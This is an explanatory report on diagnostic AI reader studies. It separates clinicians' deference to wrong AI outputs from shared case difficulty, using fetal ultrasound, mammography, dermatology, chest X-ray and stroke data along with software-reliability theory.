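# Case difficulty and deference when diagnostic AI is wrong: separating them in reader studies

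## What a low score on the AI's wrong cases can mean

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians (the "readers") interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the investigators already know. Researchers and software companies use such studies to find out whether clinicians diagnose better with an AI system and what they do when the system is wrong. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested software that looks for eight kinds of abnormality in fetal ultrasound images. The software disagreed with the study's accepted answer in 12% of cases. The physicians using it followed it 70% of the time when it had missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it had raised a false alarm.

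Those percentages may partly reflect how readily physicians defer to the software, but physicians could make the same errors without ever seeing its output. On an image where the heart is hard to make out, the software and the physician could both go wrong for the same reason, and the study would still have counted the physician as following. A low score on the cases the AI got wrong can therefore come from deference to the AI, the difficulty of the cases, or both, and which it is can't be determined from the score alone.

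### How a reader study works

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears these devices for sale. It defines a medical imaging reader study as one in which radiologists, pathologists or other readers look at images for a stated clinical purpose and give an answer, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. A survey of whether clinicians like the product does not count. There are usually two arms: an unaided arm, in which readers see only the images, and an aided arm, in which they see the images together with the AI's output.

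In the ultrasound study, 13 US physicians each read 750 still images twice, once each way, in random order and at least 28 days apart. This gap, called the washout, should let readers forget a case before they see it again. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, recommends at least four weeks.

Investigators mark the answers against a reference standard, the evidence they take as the truth about each case. The breast-screening study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used pathology for the cancers and two years of normal follow-up for the women without cancer. Morisset and colleagues had less evidence. Three experts judged each ultrasound image without knowing the eventual diagnosis or seeing the rest of the examination, and the majority decided. Panels like this make mistakes, presumably more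 often on ambiguous images, so the software may have been right and the panel wrong in some of the 12%.

Without the software, the 13 physicians correctly identified an average of 54.2% of abnormal cases (sensitivity) and 80.7% of normal cases (specificity). With it, sensitivity rose to 88.5% and specificity to 87.9%.

A third of the 750 images showed an abnormality, far more than a screening clinic would see. Petrick and colleagues explain that investigators enrich test sets with disease because it gives a study more statistical power when the disease is rare. FDA also allows a "stress test", in which investigators deliberately include many challenging cases. Either choice can change how readers behave, since a reader who notices that disease is common in the set may start reporting it more often. Investigators also partly decide how difficult the cases are, so an error rate from a reader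 study does not carry over directly to a clinic.

### Splitting the results by whether the AI was right

Sensitivity and specificity average over every case, so software that is right most of the time can raise both even if it does harm on the rest. Safety researchers therefore split the results into AI-right cases, where the AI output agrees with the reference standard, and AI-wrong cases, where it disagrees. The aided gap is the drop in aided readers' accuracy from the AI-right to the AI-wrong cases. In the ultrasound study, all the AI's mistakes were natural errors, meaning a real system produced them on its own.

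AI-wrong cases are of interest because clinicians are expected to catch the software's errors. Sonio, which makes the ultrasound software and whose staff co-wrote the study, states in the clearance file published by FDA (2025) that nobody should manage a patient solely on the software's results. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) write that users typically catch the failures of current diagnostic software before the report is final. AI-wrong cases test that claim. Brady and colleagues recommend that a hospital ask, for each kind of error it expects, how likely staff are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it, and what happens to the patient if they do not. Reader accuracy on the AI-wrong cases seems to measure the first two directly.

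A low score on the AI's wrong cases would measure deference if every mistake the reader shared with the AI were a case of it. Deference means adopting the AI's answer where the reader's own reading would have led to a different one. For example, an obstetrician sees a view of the fetal heart in which one ventricle is plainly smaller than the other. She would normally refer the patient, but the software reports "Not Suspected", so she decides that she is being overcautious and passes the image as normal. Brady and colleagues call the tendency to favour the AI's decision over a human one automation bias, and they warn that fatigue may make it worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a pattern of reliance in which the output anchors the clinician's judgment and the clinician resolves any disagreement by deferring.

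Now suppose a radiologist is looking for a stroke on the diffusion MRI scan of a patient whose symptoms began very recently. The lesion is tiny and lies in the brainstem. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* notes that readers can miss such lesions despite the scan's high sensitivity. The software marks nothing, and the radiologist misses the lesion but would also have missed it with the software switched off. This miss reflects case difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reader, without AI, gets the case wrong.

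The obstetrician and the radiologist score the same because each gave the same wrong answer as the AI. They differ only in what each would have answered alone, which an aided reading does not record. We also have reason to expect the same images to be hard for both readers and the AI. Morisset and colleagues note that working from single still frames, without the moving clips or the full examination, made the task harder for both the physicians and the AI.

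Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, distinguish adoption from error concordance. They studied family doctors in simulated consultations and ran the AI in the background even when the doctor could not see it. When a doctor submitted the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, they called it adoption if the doctor had seen the suggestion and error concordance if not. Some of the doctors who saw the suggestion would have made the same diagnosis without it, so judging the AI's influence requires comparing the two rates.

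### What the ultrasound figures leave out

In the passage that contains the 70% and the 76%, Morisset and colleagues divide the AI's errors into 26% false negatives (missed abnormalities) and 64% false positives (false alarms). These add up to 90%, and they do not account for the other 10%. It may consist of images on which the software reported "Can't be Analyzed", an output available for two of the eight findings, but this is a guess.

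The 70% for false negatives is consistent with the 30% reported for readers who did not follow the AI. For false positives, the paper puts the figure for not following at 30% in the results, but at 23% and 24% in the discussion. Only 24% is consistent with 76%, so the 76% is probably right and the 30% may have been copied by mistake from the false negatives. If "cases" means images, the AI was wrong on about 90 of the 750, with roughly 23 missed abnormalities and 58 false alarms.

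"Followed" appears to mean only that the physician's aided answer matched the AI's. The relevant comparison is how often the same physicians gave the AI's wrong answer when reading the same images unaided. The data must exist, because all 13 physicians read all 750 images without the software. But Morisset and colleagues report unaided performance only for the whole set and for subgroups such as the type of finding or the mother's weight. Neither they nor Sonio, in the clearance file, report it for the images the AI got wrong.

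The overall figures allow a rough estimate. Unaided, the physicians missed about 46% of the abnormalities. If the AI's misses fell on images of average difficulty, physicians who ignored the software completely would still have "followed" it 46% of the time. If the images were harder than average, the figure could reach 70% without any deference. Difficulty is less likely to be the full explanation for the false alarms. Unaided, the physicians raised a false alarm on about 19% of normal images, far below 76%. Difficulty alone could explain the gap only if most of the physicians, reading unaided, also misread the images on which the AI raised false alarms. The study has enough unaided false alarms to make that arithmetically possible, but it would be surprising across 58 images, so some deference seems likely.

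The physicians overruled the AI's misses mainly on two types of finding, abnormal ventricles and abnormal stomachs. In the file that FDA published, these are the two findings that physicians read best unaided, with areas under the ROC curve (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.74 and 0.84. Case difficulty could explain much of this pattern, but so could deference, since people may well lean on advice most when they are unsure. The pattern also has an exception: the physicians often overruled false alarms about situs inversus, in which organs lie on the wrong side of the body, although their unaided score for the chest version was only 0.62. The breakdown by finding may partly reflect where the software erred most often, since abnormal ventricles are prominent both among the false alarms that physicians followed and among those that they did not.

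Without the physicians' unaided answers, we can't tell how many of the 30% of AI errors they did not follow were corrections, or how many of the 70% they followed were deference. Morisset and colleagues describe the errors that physicians did not follow as corrections, and as a sign of synergy between human and AI. But a physician who calls an image normal when the software flags it may never have doubted it, in which case there was nothing to correct.

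### Why it matters which explanation holds

If deference is the cause, the patient is worse off than if the doctor had worked alone, and the remedy is to change how the doctor and the software work together. Brady and colleagues recommend continuing education about what the AI can and cannot do, training on the kinds of case where it tends to fail, and information about how confident it is. A hospital could also have the software show its answer only after the doctor has committed to one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tried the simpler step of telling people that the AI makes mistakes.

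None of this helps the radiologist with the brainstem stroke. Her patient is no worse off than if the software had never been there, and switching it off would change nothing. What she needs is more information: a better image, a repeat scan once the lesion has had time to show, another kind of test, or a second reader of the sort that many breast-screening programmes already use. (A second reader will help only so far as she does not find the same image hard for the same reason.)

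Treating the wrong cause of a low score can reduce accuracy or leave the problem in place. Readers who learn to distrust the software because of a deference problem they do not have may start to reject its output when it is right, which in the ultrasound study was 88% of the time. Brady and colleagues call this under-reliance, and it reduces accuracy just as over-reliance does. If readers are in fact deferring, a hospital that buys better scanners will not stop them from doing so.

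Researchers can use three kinds of study design to estimate how readers would have answered without the AI. First, they can add a control arm in which readers see the same cases unaided. This gives the unaided gap (how much less accurate unaided readers are on AI-wrong cases than on AI-right cases) and the same-case loss (how much accuracy on the AI-wrong cases falls when readers have the AI). Second, they can match AI-wrong cases with AI-right cases of similar difficulty, or adjust for difficulty statistically, and see how much of the aided gap remains. Third, they can change the AI's output on a given case and measure the advice effect, which is how much more accurate readers are on that case with the right output than with the wrong one. The wrong output is often a planted error, meaning one that the investigators wrote or altered and presented as the AI's.

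There is little experimental evidence for ultrasound. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidance for sonographers, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. The controlled experiments on automation bias that it draws on come from mammography, chest radiography and pathology.

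## How difficulty and deference combine

A reader can see a case with no AI output, correct output, or incorrect output, and the chance of a correct answer differs among the three. In a hypothetical example, a fetal heart image shows one ventricle that is slightly small. On their own, 60% of obstetricians would call the image abnormal, compared with 85% if the software flagged it and 35% if the software called it normal. Real software gives only one answer for this image, so an ordinary study arm with AI assistance would measure either the 85% or the 35%.

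On this image, reader accuracy is 85% when the AI output is right and 35% when it is wrong, so the advice effect is 50 points. Compared with working alone, readers gain 25 points from right output and lose 25 from wrong output.

The aided and unaided gaps each compare two different groups of images. Write U for unaided accuracy and A for aided accuracy, averaged over either the AI-right or the AI-wrong cases:

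- aided gap = A(right) − A(wrong)
- unaided gap = U(right) − U(wrong)
- gain on AI-right cases = A(right) − U(right)
- same-case loss = U(wrong) − A(wrong)

If we add up the last three lines, the U terms cancel and leave A(right) − A(wrong), which is the aided gap. So:

aided gap = unaided gap + gain on AI-right cases + same-case loss on AI-wrong cases

This decomposition is simple subtraction, so it holds in any reader study with both aided and unaided arms, whatever the readers do. The unaided gap comes from readers who saw no AI output, so it can't include any deference. The AI's influence is in the gain and the loss, and the gain is good for patients. Software widens the aided gap both when it helps readers on the cases it gets right and when it misleads them on the cases it gets wrong, so a wide aided gap is not in itself a sign of harm.

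The same-case loss is closer to what safety researchers want to know, but it isn't quite a measure of deference. It is a net figure, since a false alarm might make some readers look again and get a case right that they would otherwise have got wrong. Readers can also do worse with an AI without adopting its answer. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss tools that mark suspicious areas of a mammogram with "prompts". They point out that checking many false prompts takes time and attention, so a reader may not finish searching the image and can miss a cancer even when the tool has marked it correctly.

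### An invented example

In a hypothetical study of 100 cases, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Unaided readers are right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The AI makes 12 errors, 4 on easy cases and 8 on hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI right | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Unaided reader accuracy | 95% | 60% | 88% |

Readers who saw the AI's output and ignored it completely would get an average of 76 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.60 = 79.4 of the 88 AI-right cases right, or 90.2%. On the 12 AI-wrong cases they would get 4 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.60 = 8.6 right, or 71.7%. The aided gap would be 18.6 points even without any deference, because hard cases make up two thirds of the AI-wrong group and only 14% of the AI-right group. Someone who had only the aided results would see readers' error rate almost triple when the AI was wrong, from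 9.8% to 28.3%, and might well conclude that the AI was misleading the readers.

Suppose the readers now defer to the AI, and this lowers their accuracy on the AI-wrong cases by 20 points, to 51.7%. The aided gap grows to 38.6 points. Deference accounts for 20 of those points, a little over half, so attributing the whole gap to deference would make its effect look almost twice as large as it is.

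That calculation is simplified because it leaves accuracy on the AI-right cases at 90.2%. Readers who follow wrong output presumably follow right output too. If doing so raises their accuracy on the AI-right cases by 5 points, the aided gap widens further, to 43.6 points. Their overall accuracy still rises from 88% to 90%, because a 5-point gain on 88 cases outweighs a 20-point loss on 12.

The aided gap also depends heavily on which cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose all 12 of its errors fall on easy cases, perhaps because it mistakes surgical clips for disease, which no human reader would do. Unaided readers now score 95.0% on the AI-wrong cases and 87.0% on the AI-right ones, so the unaided gap is minus 8 points. If we add the same 20-point loss from deference and leave out the gain, the aided gap is only 12 points. Readers who defer equally to both AIs would look about three times as deferential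 with one as with the other.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worked out the mathematics of shared errors in the 1980s, for software that had to be very reliable. One approach, called N-version programming, was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. Engineers hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently. In that case, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on only one in a million.

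Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was misplaced. They imagined a large population of programmers who could have been given the job, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. If two of these programs are drawn independently at random, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs users supply, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input, so that no input is harder than any other.

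*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), calls θ the "difficulty function", which is the same idea as case difficulty but with programs in place of readers. Their small example has five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. The correct figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. They explain that when one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. An AI's error on an image is likewise evidence that the image is difficult.

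John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, but voting among three of them was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as using one.

Two programs by similar teams are a poor model of an AI and a radiologist, who may find quite different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dealt with this by letting the two versions come from different methods of development, each with its own difficulty function. The result is:

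chance that both fail = (average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two failure probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero if A's failure probability doesn't help predict B's. If it is negative, as with the AI that had trouble with surgical clips, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which A and B have the same failure probability as each other on every case.

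Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula to medical imaging. A was a tool that places prompts on mammograms, B was the person reading the mammograms, and the failure was a missed cancer. They first assumed that the reader searches the film unaided before looking at the prompts, so a cancer is missed only if both the tool and the reader overlook it. The probability of that is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance. The larger the covariance, the less the tool adds, because it overlooks more of the cancers that the reader would overlook anyway.

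The formula needs no assumption about how unaided readers behave. They have not seen the AI's output, so their errors on a given image can't depend on it, and only the image connects their errors to the AI's. A finished AI usually gives the same output every time it processes the same image, which makes its failure probability on that image either 0 or 1, but Littlewood and colleagues show that the formula still works.

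In the 100-case example, the AI and the unaided readers both err on 12% of cases. Independence would have them err together on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of occasions. In fact it is 3.4%, so the covariance is 1.96%. The unaided gap follows from this with a little algebra:

unaided gap = covariance ÷ (AI's error rate × AI's success rate)

Here that is 0.0196 ÷ (0.12 × 0.88) = 0.186, the same 18.6 points as before. So the unaided gap is the covariance on another scale, and a reader study with an unaided arm measures something that software engineers could rarely measure at all. Littlewood and colleagues remark that nobody can estimate θ for a new program, because it would take a great many independently written versions. A reader study with a dozen or more readers has, in effect, a dozen versions of the human side. (If the investigators plant errors at random instead of using the AI's own, the covariance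 and the unaided gap are both zero on average.)

### How difficulty changes the size of deference

So far we have treated difficulty only as a confounder, a shared cause of the AI's errors and the readers' errors. It can also be an effect modifier, meaning that the AI's influence on readers varies with difficulty. In the invented example, deference lowered readers' accuracy by a flat 20 points on the AI-wrong cases, as if readers were equally suggestible on easy and hard cases.

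Strigini and colleagues soon gave up the assumption that prompts leave the reader's own judgement untouched. Finding a suspicious feature and deciding what it is may not be separate steps for the reader, and she might judge a feature differently because the tool had found it. They also doubted that readers would always look at the films before the prompts, as intended. Their replacement model therefore lets the tool influence the reader in any way. For each class of cases, it includes the probability that the tool fails, the probability that the reader fails when the tool has failed, and the probability that she fails when it has succeeded. The difference between the reader's two failure probabilities, called t, is the advice effect for that class if its cases really are alike.

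They illustrate the model with numbers they describe as realistic in size but not taken from any real tool. In a trial, 80% of the cancers are easy and 20% are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy cancers. Readers miss 18% of the easy cancers that the tool misses and 14% of those it catches, so t is 4 percentage points. The tool misses 41% of the difficult cancers. Readers miss 90% of the difficult cancers that the tool misses and 40% of those it catches, so t is 50 percentage points.

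Given these numbers, a reader study would find that readers missed 61% of the cancers that the tool missed and 18% of those it prompted, an aided gap of 43 points. Yet the average advice effect over all the cancers in the trial is only 13 points. Confounding accounts for 12 of the 43 points, because the cancers that the tool misses are mostly difficult ones, which readers miss more often even when the tool prompts them. The other 31 points are the advice effect on the cancers that the tool actually missed, so they do reflect its influence on readers. This effect is well above the 13-point average because the tool tends to miss the cancers for which the lack of a prompt most increases readers' miss rate.

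The formula for the readers' overall miss rate contains the same interaction:

readers' miss rate = average miss rate with right output + (tool's miss rate × average t) + covariance of the tool's miss rate with t

With these numbers the terms are 19.2%, 1.8% and 2.5%, which add up to 23.5%. The covariance (2.5%) is larger than the term that uses the averages (1.8%), so an estimate based only on the tool's average miss rate and the average advice effect would leave out more than half of the harm from the tool's misses. Strigini and colleagues conclude that designers can help readers more by reducing the tool's misses on difficult cancers than on easy ones. With the mix of cases they assume for real screening (90% easy, 10% difficult), a tenfold cut in the tool's misses on easy cancers would lower the readers' miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers would lower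 it to 17.1%.

The aided gap also depends on the mix of cases. In the screening mix, it is 31 points instead of 43, even though the tool and the readers behave exactly as before on each kind of cancer. Two studies of the same software could easily differ by this much just because one included more difficult cases. Subtracting the unaided gap would not fully solve the problem, because the gain and loss that remain are still specific to that mix.

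Strigini and colleagues warn that t compares right output with wrong output, and does not compare either with no output. They also warn that if readers came to distrust the tool and ignored its output completely, t would be zero, but the readers might still do worse than they would alone because the tool distracted them. In this report's terms, that would be a same-case loss with an advice effect of zero.

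The other warning is about confounding. A large t for a class of cases may mean that readers depend on the tool for those cases, or that the class mixes easier cases, on which tool and reader both tend to succeed, with harder ones, on which both tend to fail. In the 100-case example, treating all 100 cases as one class gives a t of 18.6 points even though the readers ignore the AI. Strigini and colleagues thought it safer to call t a "coherence index", because it shows only that tool and reader tend to be right and wrong together. Telling the two explanations apart would take a finer analysis and perhaps a larger trial, and they acknowledged that it might be infeasible.

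### Why a sensible reader defers more on hard cases

The 50 points and the 4 points in that model are assumptions, but the ordinary rule for combining evidence gives a good reason to expect a difference in this direction.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose that some software flags 90% of abnormal images and 10% of normal ones, and that half of the images are abnormal, so the odds are even before anyone looks. A flag is nine times as probable on an abnormal image as on a normal one, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A reader judges an image to be normal, with odds of 5:1, and then the software flags it. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that the image is abnormal, 1:5, by 9. The odds are now 9:5 in favour of abnormal, so she should change her answer.

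On another image she is more confident and puts the odds at 20:1 in favour of normal. The same flag from the software lowers them to 20:9, which still favours normal, so she should keep her answer. When the starting odds are even, as they are here, she should switch whenever the likelihood ratio of the advice is greater than the odds she reached by herself.

Few readers do this arithmetic, but it shows that even a reader who weighs advice correctly will defer on some images and not on others. She will defer where her own evidence is weak, which is mostly on the hard images. A deference rate of, say, 30% therefore depends on the reader, the software and the set of cases.

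Deference is not always a mistake in reasoning. If the odds are 9:5 in favor of the AI's answer, a reader who switches to it will be right about 64% of the time and wrong about 36%. When investigators split the results by whether the AI was right, all the wrong switches fall into the AI-wrong group, where they look like a failure to think independently, while the correct ones fall into the AI-right group and count as a benefit of the software.

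Real readers seem to rely on a computer more when they are unsure. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that great uncertainty can make people rely on a tool more than they normally would, even if they don't trust it, especially when they have no better source of information. They cite their group's 2004 mammography experiment, in which many of the cancers were hard to detect.

### Silence as evidence, and its limit

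An AI can also influence a reader by giving no alarm. The makers of mammography prompting tools told readers to treat prompts purely as a way of drawing attention, and never to drop a suspicion because the tool had left an area unmarked. A reader who did so anyway could seem complacent. Alberdi and colleagues argue that she may be behaving quite rationally, and call this "normative reliance". ("Reliance" here means taking no action because the machine indicates that all is well, as opposed to "compliance", which means acting on an alarm.)

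Readers may come to rely on the absence of a prompt in two ways. Most prompts are false, so readers learn that an unmarked film probably contains no cancer, and they search it less thoroughly. Readers may also notice that a sensitive tool leads them to recall more women than the clinic can handle, and respond by requiring stronger evidence before they recall anyone for an unprompted feature. Either habit could be a good policy on average, but both will make readers miss some cancers they would have caught without the tool.

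A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how informative a missing prompt can be. Suppose a tool leaves 30% of healthy women's films unmarked and fails to mark 10% of cancers. An unmarked film is then three times as probable if the woman is healthy. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, the odds against it go from 99:1 to about 300:1 when the tool marks nothing. A reader who ignored that information would make worse decisions than she could with it. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore warn that an instruction to ignore the presence or absence of prompts could be "normatively incorrect". They also doubt that readers could obey it, because reactions to a missing prompt may be involuntary.

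Case difficulty limits this defence of deference. Multiplying the reader's odds by the tool's likelihood ratio is correct only if the tool's errors are independent of the reader's, given whether the disease is present. If the same cases are hard for both, the average likelihood ratio overstates how informative the tool is on the cases where she most wants help. Suppose that the tool with the 10% miss rate misses 30% of subtle cancers. It is then silent as often on subtle cancers as on healthy films, so its silence gives a reader wondering about a faint shadow no evidence either way. The handbook chapter reports this kind of pattern from a British mammography trial, where the tool was less likely to give useful support on the cases that readers found harder.

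In the 100-case example, suppose for simplicity that half the cases are abnormal and that the AI and the readers are equally likely to err in either direction. The AI is right on 88 cases and wrong on 12, so a reader who knows only its overall record will give its answer a likelihood ratio of 88 ÷ 12, or about 7.3. On an easy case, her own reading has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so she keeps it when the two disagree. On a hard case, her reading has a ratio of only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, so she adopts the AI's answer instead. But the AI is also right on only 60% of the hard cases, so she should give its answer a ratio of 1.5 on those cases, the same as her own.

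Her accuracy on the hard cases stays at 60%, because she has swapped her own errors for an equal number of the AI's. Her overall accuracy stays at 88%. The split by AI correctness, on the other hand, changes completely. She now scores 95.7% on the AI-right cases and 31.7% on the AI-wrong ones, an aided gap of 64 points. By the identity, about 19 of these are the unaided gap, 5 are the gain on the AI-right cases and 40 are the same-case loss. Safety researchers would find that loss alarming, and rightly so for the patients concerned, but across all 100 cases her deference has made no difference to the number of correct diagnoses. (If 12 errors had been planted at random in the same set, her average loss on them would have been 12 points, since only a fifth would have landed on hard cases.)

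Deferring to the AI on hard cases would have raised the reader's accuracy on them from 60% to 88% if the AI had been as accurate on those cases as on the others. Whether it is reasonable for a reader to follow an AI when in doubt therefore depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the reader's own, which cannot be determined from the AI's overall accuracy.

She may not learn this from experience with the software either. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues call it over-optimistic to assume, as some researchers do, that misplaced reliance fades as users get to know a tool's strengths and weaknesses. They argue that readers learn to recognise some situations in which a tool fails, but mostly those in which the readers are themselves reliable and need it less. When both get a hard case wrong, the reader sees that the tool's output matches her own reading, and she has no reason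 to suspect an error unless she learns the patient's later history.

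## Evidence that AI errors fall on cases readers also find hard

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how far an AI's errors overlap with those of clinicians working alone by sorting cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs on 9.5% and the AI on 7.5%. Both err on 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. Their proposal is meant for large language models, and they know of no hospital that has published the four counts for one. Studies of imaging AI rarely publish all four either, but several give enough figures to work out part of the overlap.

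### Cancers that AI misses on mammograms

Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a commercial AI system on 26,693 standard mammograms and 4,824 three-dimensional ones from 2010 to 2019, and compared its output with the radiologists' original reports. They counted a cancer if a state registry recorded it within a year of the screening. The AI sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. According to *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025), the radiologists had found 88.6% of the cancers on standard mammograms, while the AI found 74.4% if only elevated risk counts as an alarm and 94.0% if intermediate risk counts too. About a fifth of the cancers therefore count as AI errors only at the stricter threshold.

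Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the cancers the AI missed were commonly smaller and had no microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. Small cancers are usually harder to see, which suggests that the AI and human readers have difficulty with some of the same cases. The evidence is indirect because a small cancer can still stand out if it contains bright specks of calcium.

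Sung Eun Song and colleagues in Seoul came closer to measuring the overlap. They ran another commercial product on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers, and counted a cancer as missed if the software did not mark the right place. The software missed 154 cancers (14%), according to AuntMinnie's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the AI had missed then judged whether each cancer was "actionable" or "under threshold". They judged 62% of the AI's misses actionable, and radiologists had also missed about a third of them, according to *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The cancers the AI missed tended to be small, of low grade, in dense tissue or outside the usual parts of the breast.

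So radiologists could see most of the cancers the AI missed. But they missed one third of them, about three times the 11.4% miss rate of the UCLA radiologists. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in their patients and in which cancers they count. Calculating the unaided gap properly would require the radiologists' miss rate on the 943 cancers that Song's AI found.

Other researchers have tested AI on cancers that radiologists missed. At Massachusetts General Hospital, an AI found about 90% of the cancers that radiologists had detected on three-dimensional mammograms but only 32% of those they had missed, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Detects Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers Previously Undetected by Radiologists*. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* reports that a different product at the same hospital located 73 of 224 missed cancers, or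 32.6%.

A rough calculation from these figures shows how much radiologists' miss rate could differ between cancers that an AI misses and cancers that it finds. Suppose that radiologists find 88.6% of cancers, as at UCLA, and that an AI finds 90% of those and 32% of the rest. Of 1,000 cancers, radiologists miss 114. The AI misses about 89 of the 886 they find and 78 of the 114 they miss. Radiologists working alone would then miss 47% of the cancers that the AI misses and only 4% of those it finds. This gap of more than 40 points would arise without any deference to the AI.

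Some of the cancers that radiologists "missed" may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case no reader or AI could have found them. A Swedish trial partly avoids this problem because women had both a standard and a three-dimensional mammogram, so cancers that radiologists could see only in three dimensions were certainly present at screening. AuntMinnie's *AI finds cancer on mammography but falls short of double reading* reports that the AI found 71 of the 95 cancers that radiologists could see on standard mammograms (75%), but 18 of the 41 that they could see only in three dimensions (44%).

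Some of the cancers that humans miss are not hard cases, however. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 14 radiologists to look at 26 cancers on which an AI and earlier human readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the 15 cancers the AI had missed and 21 mm for the 11 that humans had missed. The radiologists called the lesion "very visible" in 26% of their readings of the human misses. Overlooking a large, visible cancer is presumably often a lapse of attention, and there is no reason to expect the same lapse from software. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian study, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists review 46 cancers that came to light between screenings. The radiologists classed eight as obvious findings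 that the original readers should have caught, and the AI had given seven of those eight its highest risk score. The reviewers knew where each cancer was, which would make it look more obvious, but lapses like these still keep the overlap between AI and human errors well short of complete.

### Skin, chest, brain and aorta

Dermatology provides a more direct measurement. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks to sort close-up images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All five got the same 823 images wrong. To see how many images all five would get wrong by chance, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. The count was nearly always between 0 and 3.

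Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that every network had got wrong and 80 that every network had got right. They saw no AI output. Their accuracy was 29.6% on the first group and 66.2% on the second, a gap of almost 37 points. (Judging from the published counts, these figures are the accuracy of the majority diagnosis on the 152 and 74 images that had one.) The dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the first group. Melanomas were far more common in that group, but the mix of diseases can't explain the gap, since the dermatologists did worse on the first group within each of the eight diagnoses. They recognised 53% of the melanomas in the first group and 90% of those in the second.

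Cino and colleagues compared two extremes and left out every image on which the networks disagreed, so a reader study with a single AI would probably find a smaller gap. Still, they suggest that harder images may explain an earlier finding by Han and colleagues that physicians were less accurate on images an AI misclassified.

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had 69 physicians each diagnose 12 chest X-rays, three of them without any AI output. On the images without AI output, physicians were right 45% of the time where the AI would have been right and 24% where it would have been wrong. When they did see the AI's diagnosis, they scored 27% on the images it got wrong, no worse than without it. Solomon and colleagues write that physicians trust the AI too much, but also that the images the AI got wrong may just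 have been harder. The unaided figures favour the second explanation, but only weakly, because the study used just 24 images, of which the AI got about eight wrong, and the confidence intervals around the 45% and the 24% overlap.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, the AI and the hospital's radiologists missed the same strokes far more often than chance would predict, but the overlap was still small. Of 3,623 patients with strokes, the radiologists had missed 54 in their reports and the AI missed about 145. Both missed the same 11, when about two would be expected if their errors were independent. All 11 had strokes that the study defined as challenging, meaning very small ones, or slightly larger ones in the front of the brain on scans from the first three hours. The radiologists therefore missed about 7.6% of the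 strokes that the AI missed and 1.2% of those it found, a sixfold difference. Among readers this good, who also knew the patients' histories, shared difficulty could account for only about six percentage points of the gap in miss rates between strokes the AI missed and strokes it found when readers use the AI.

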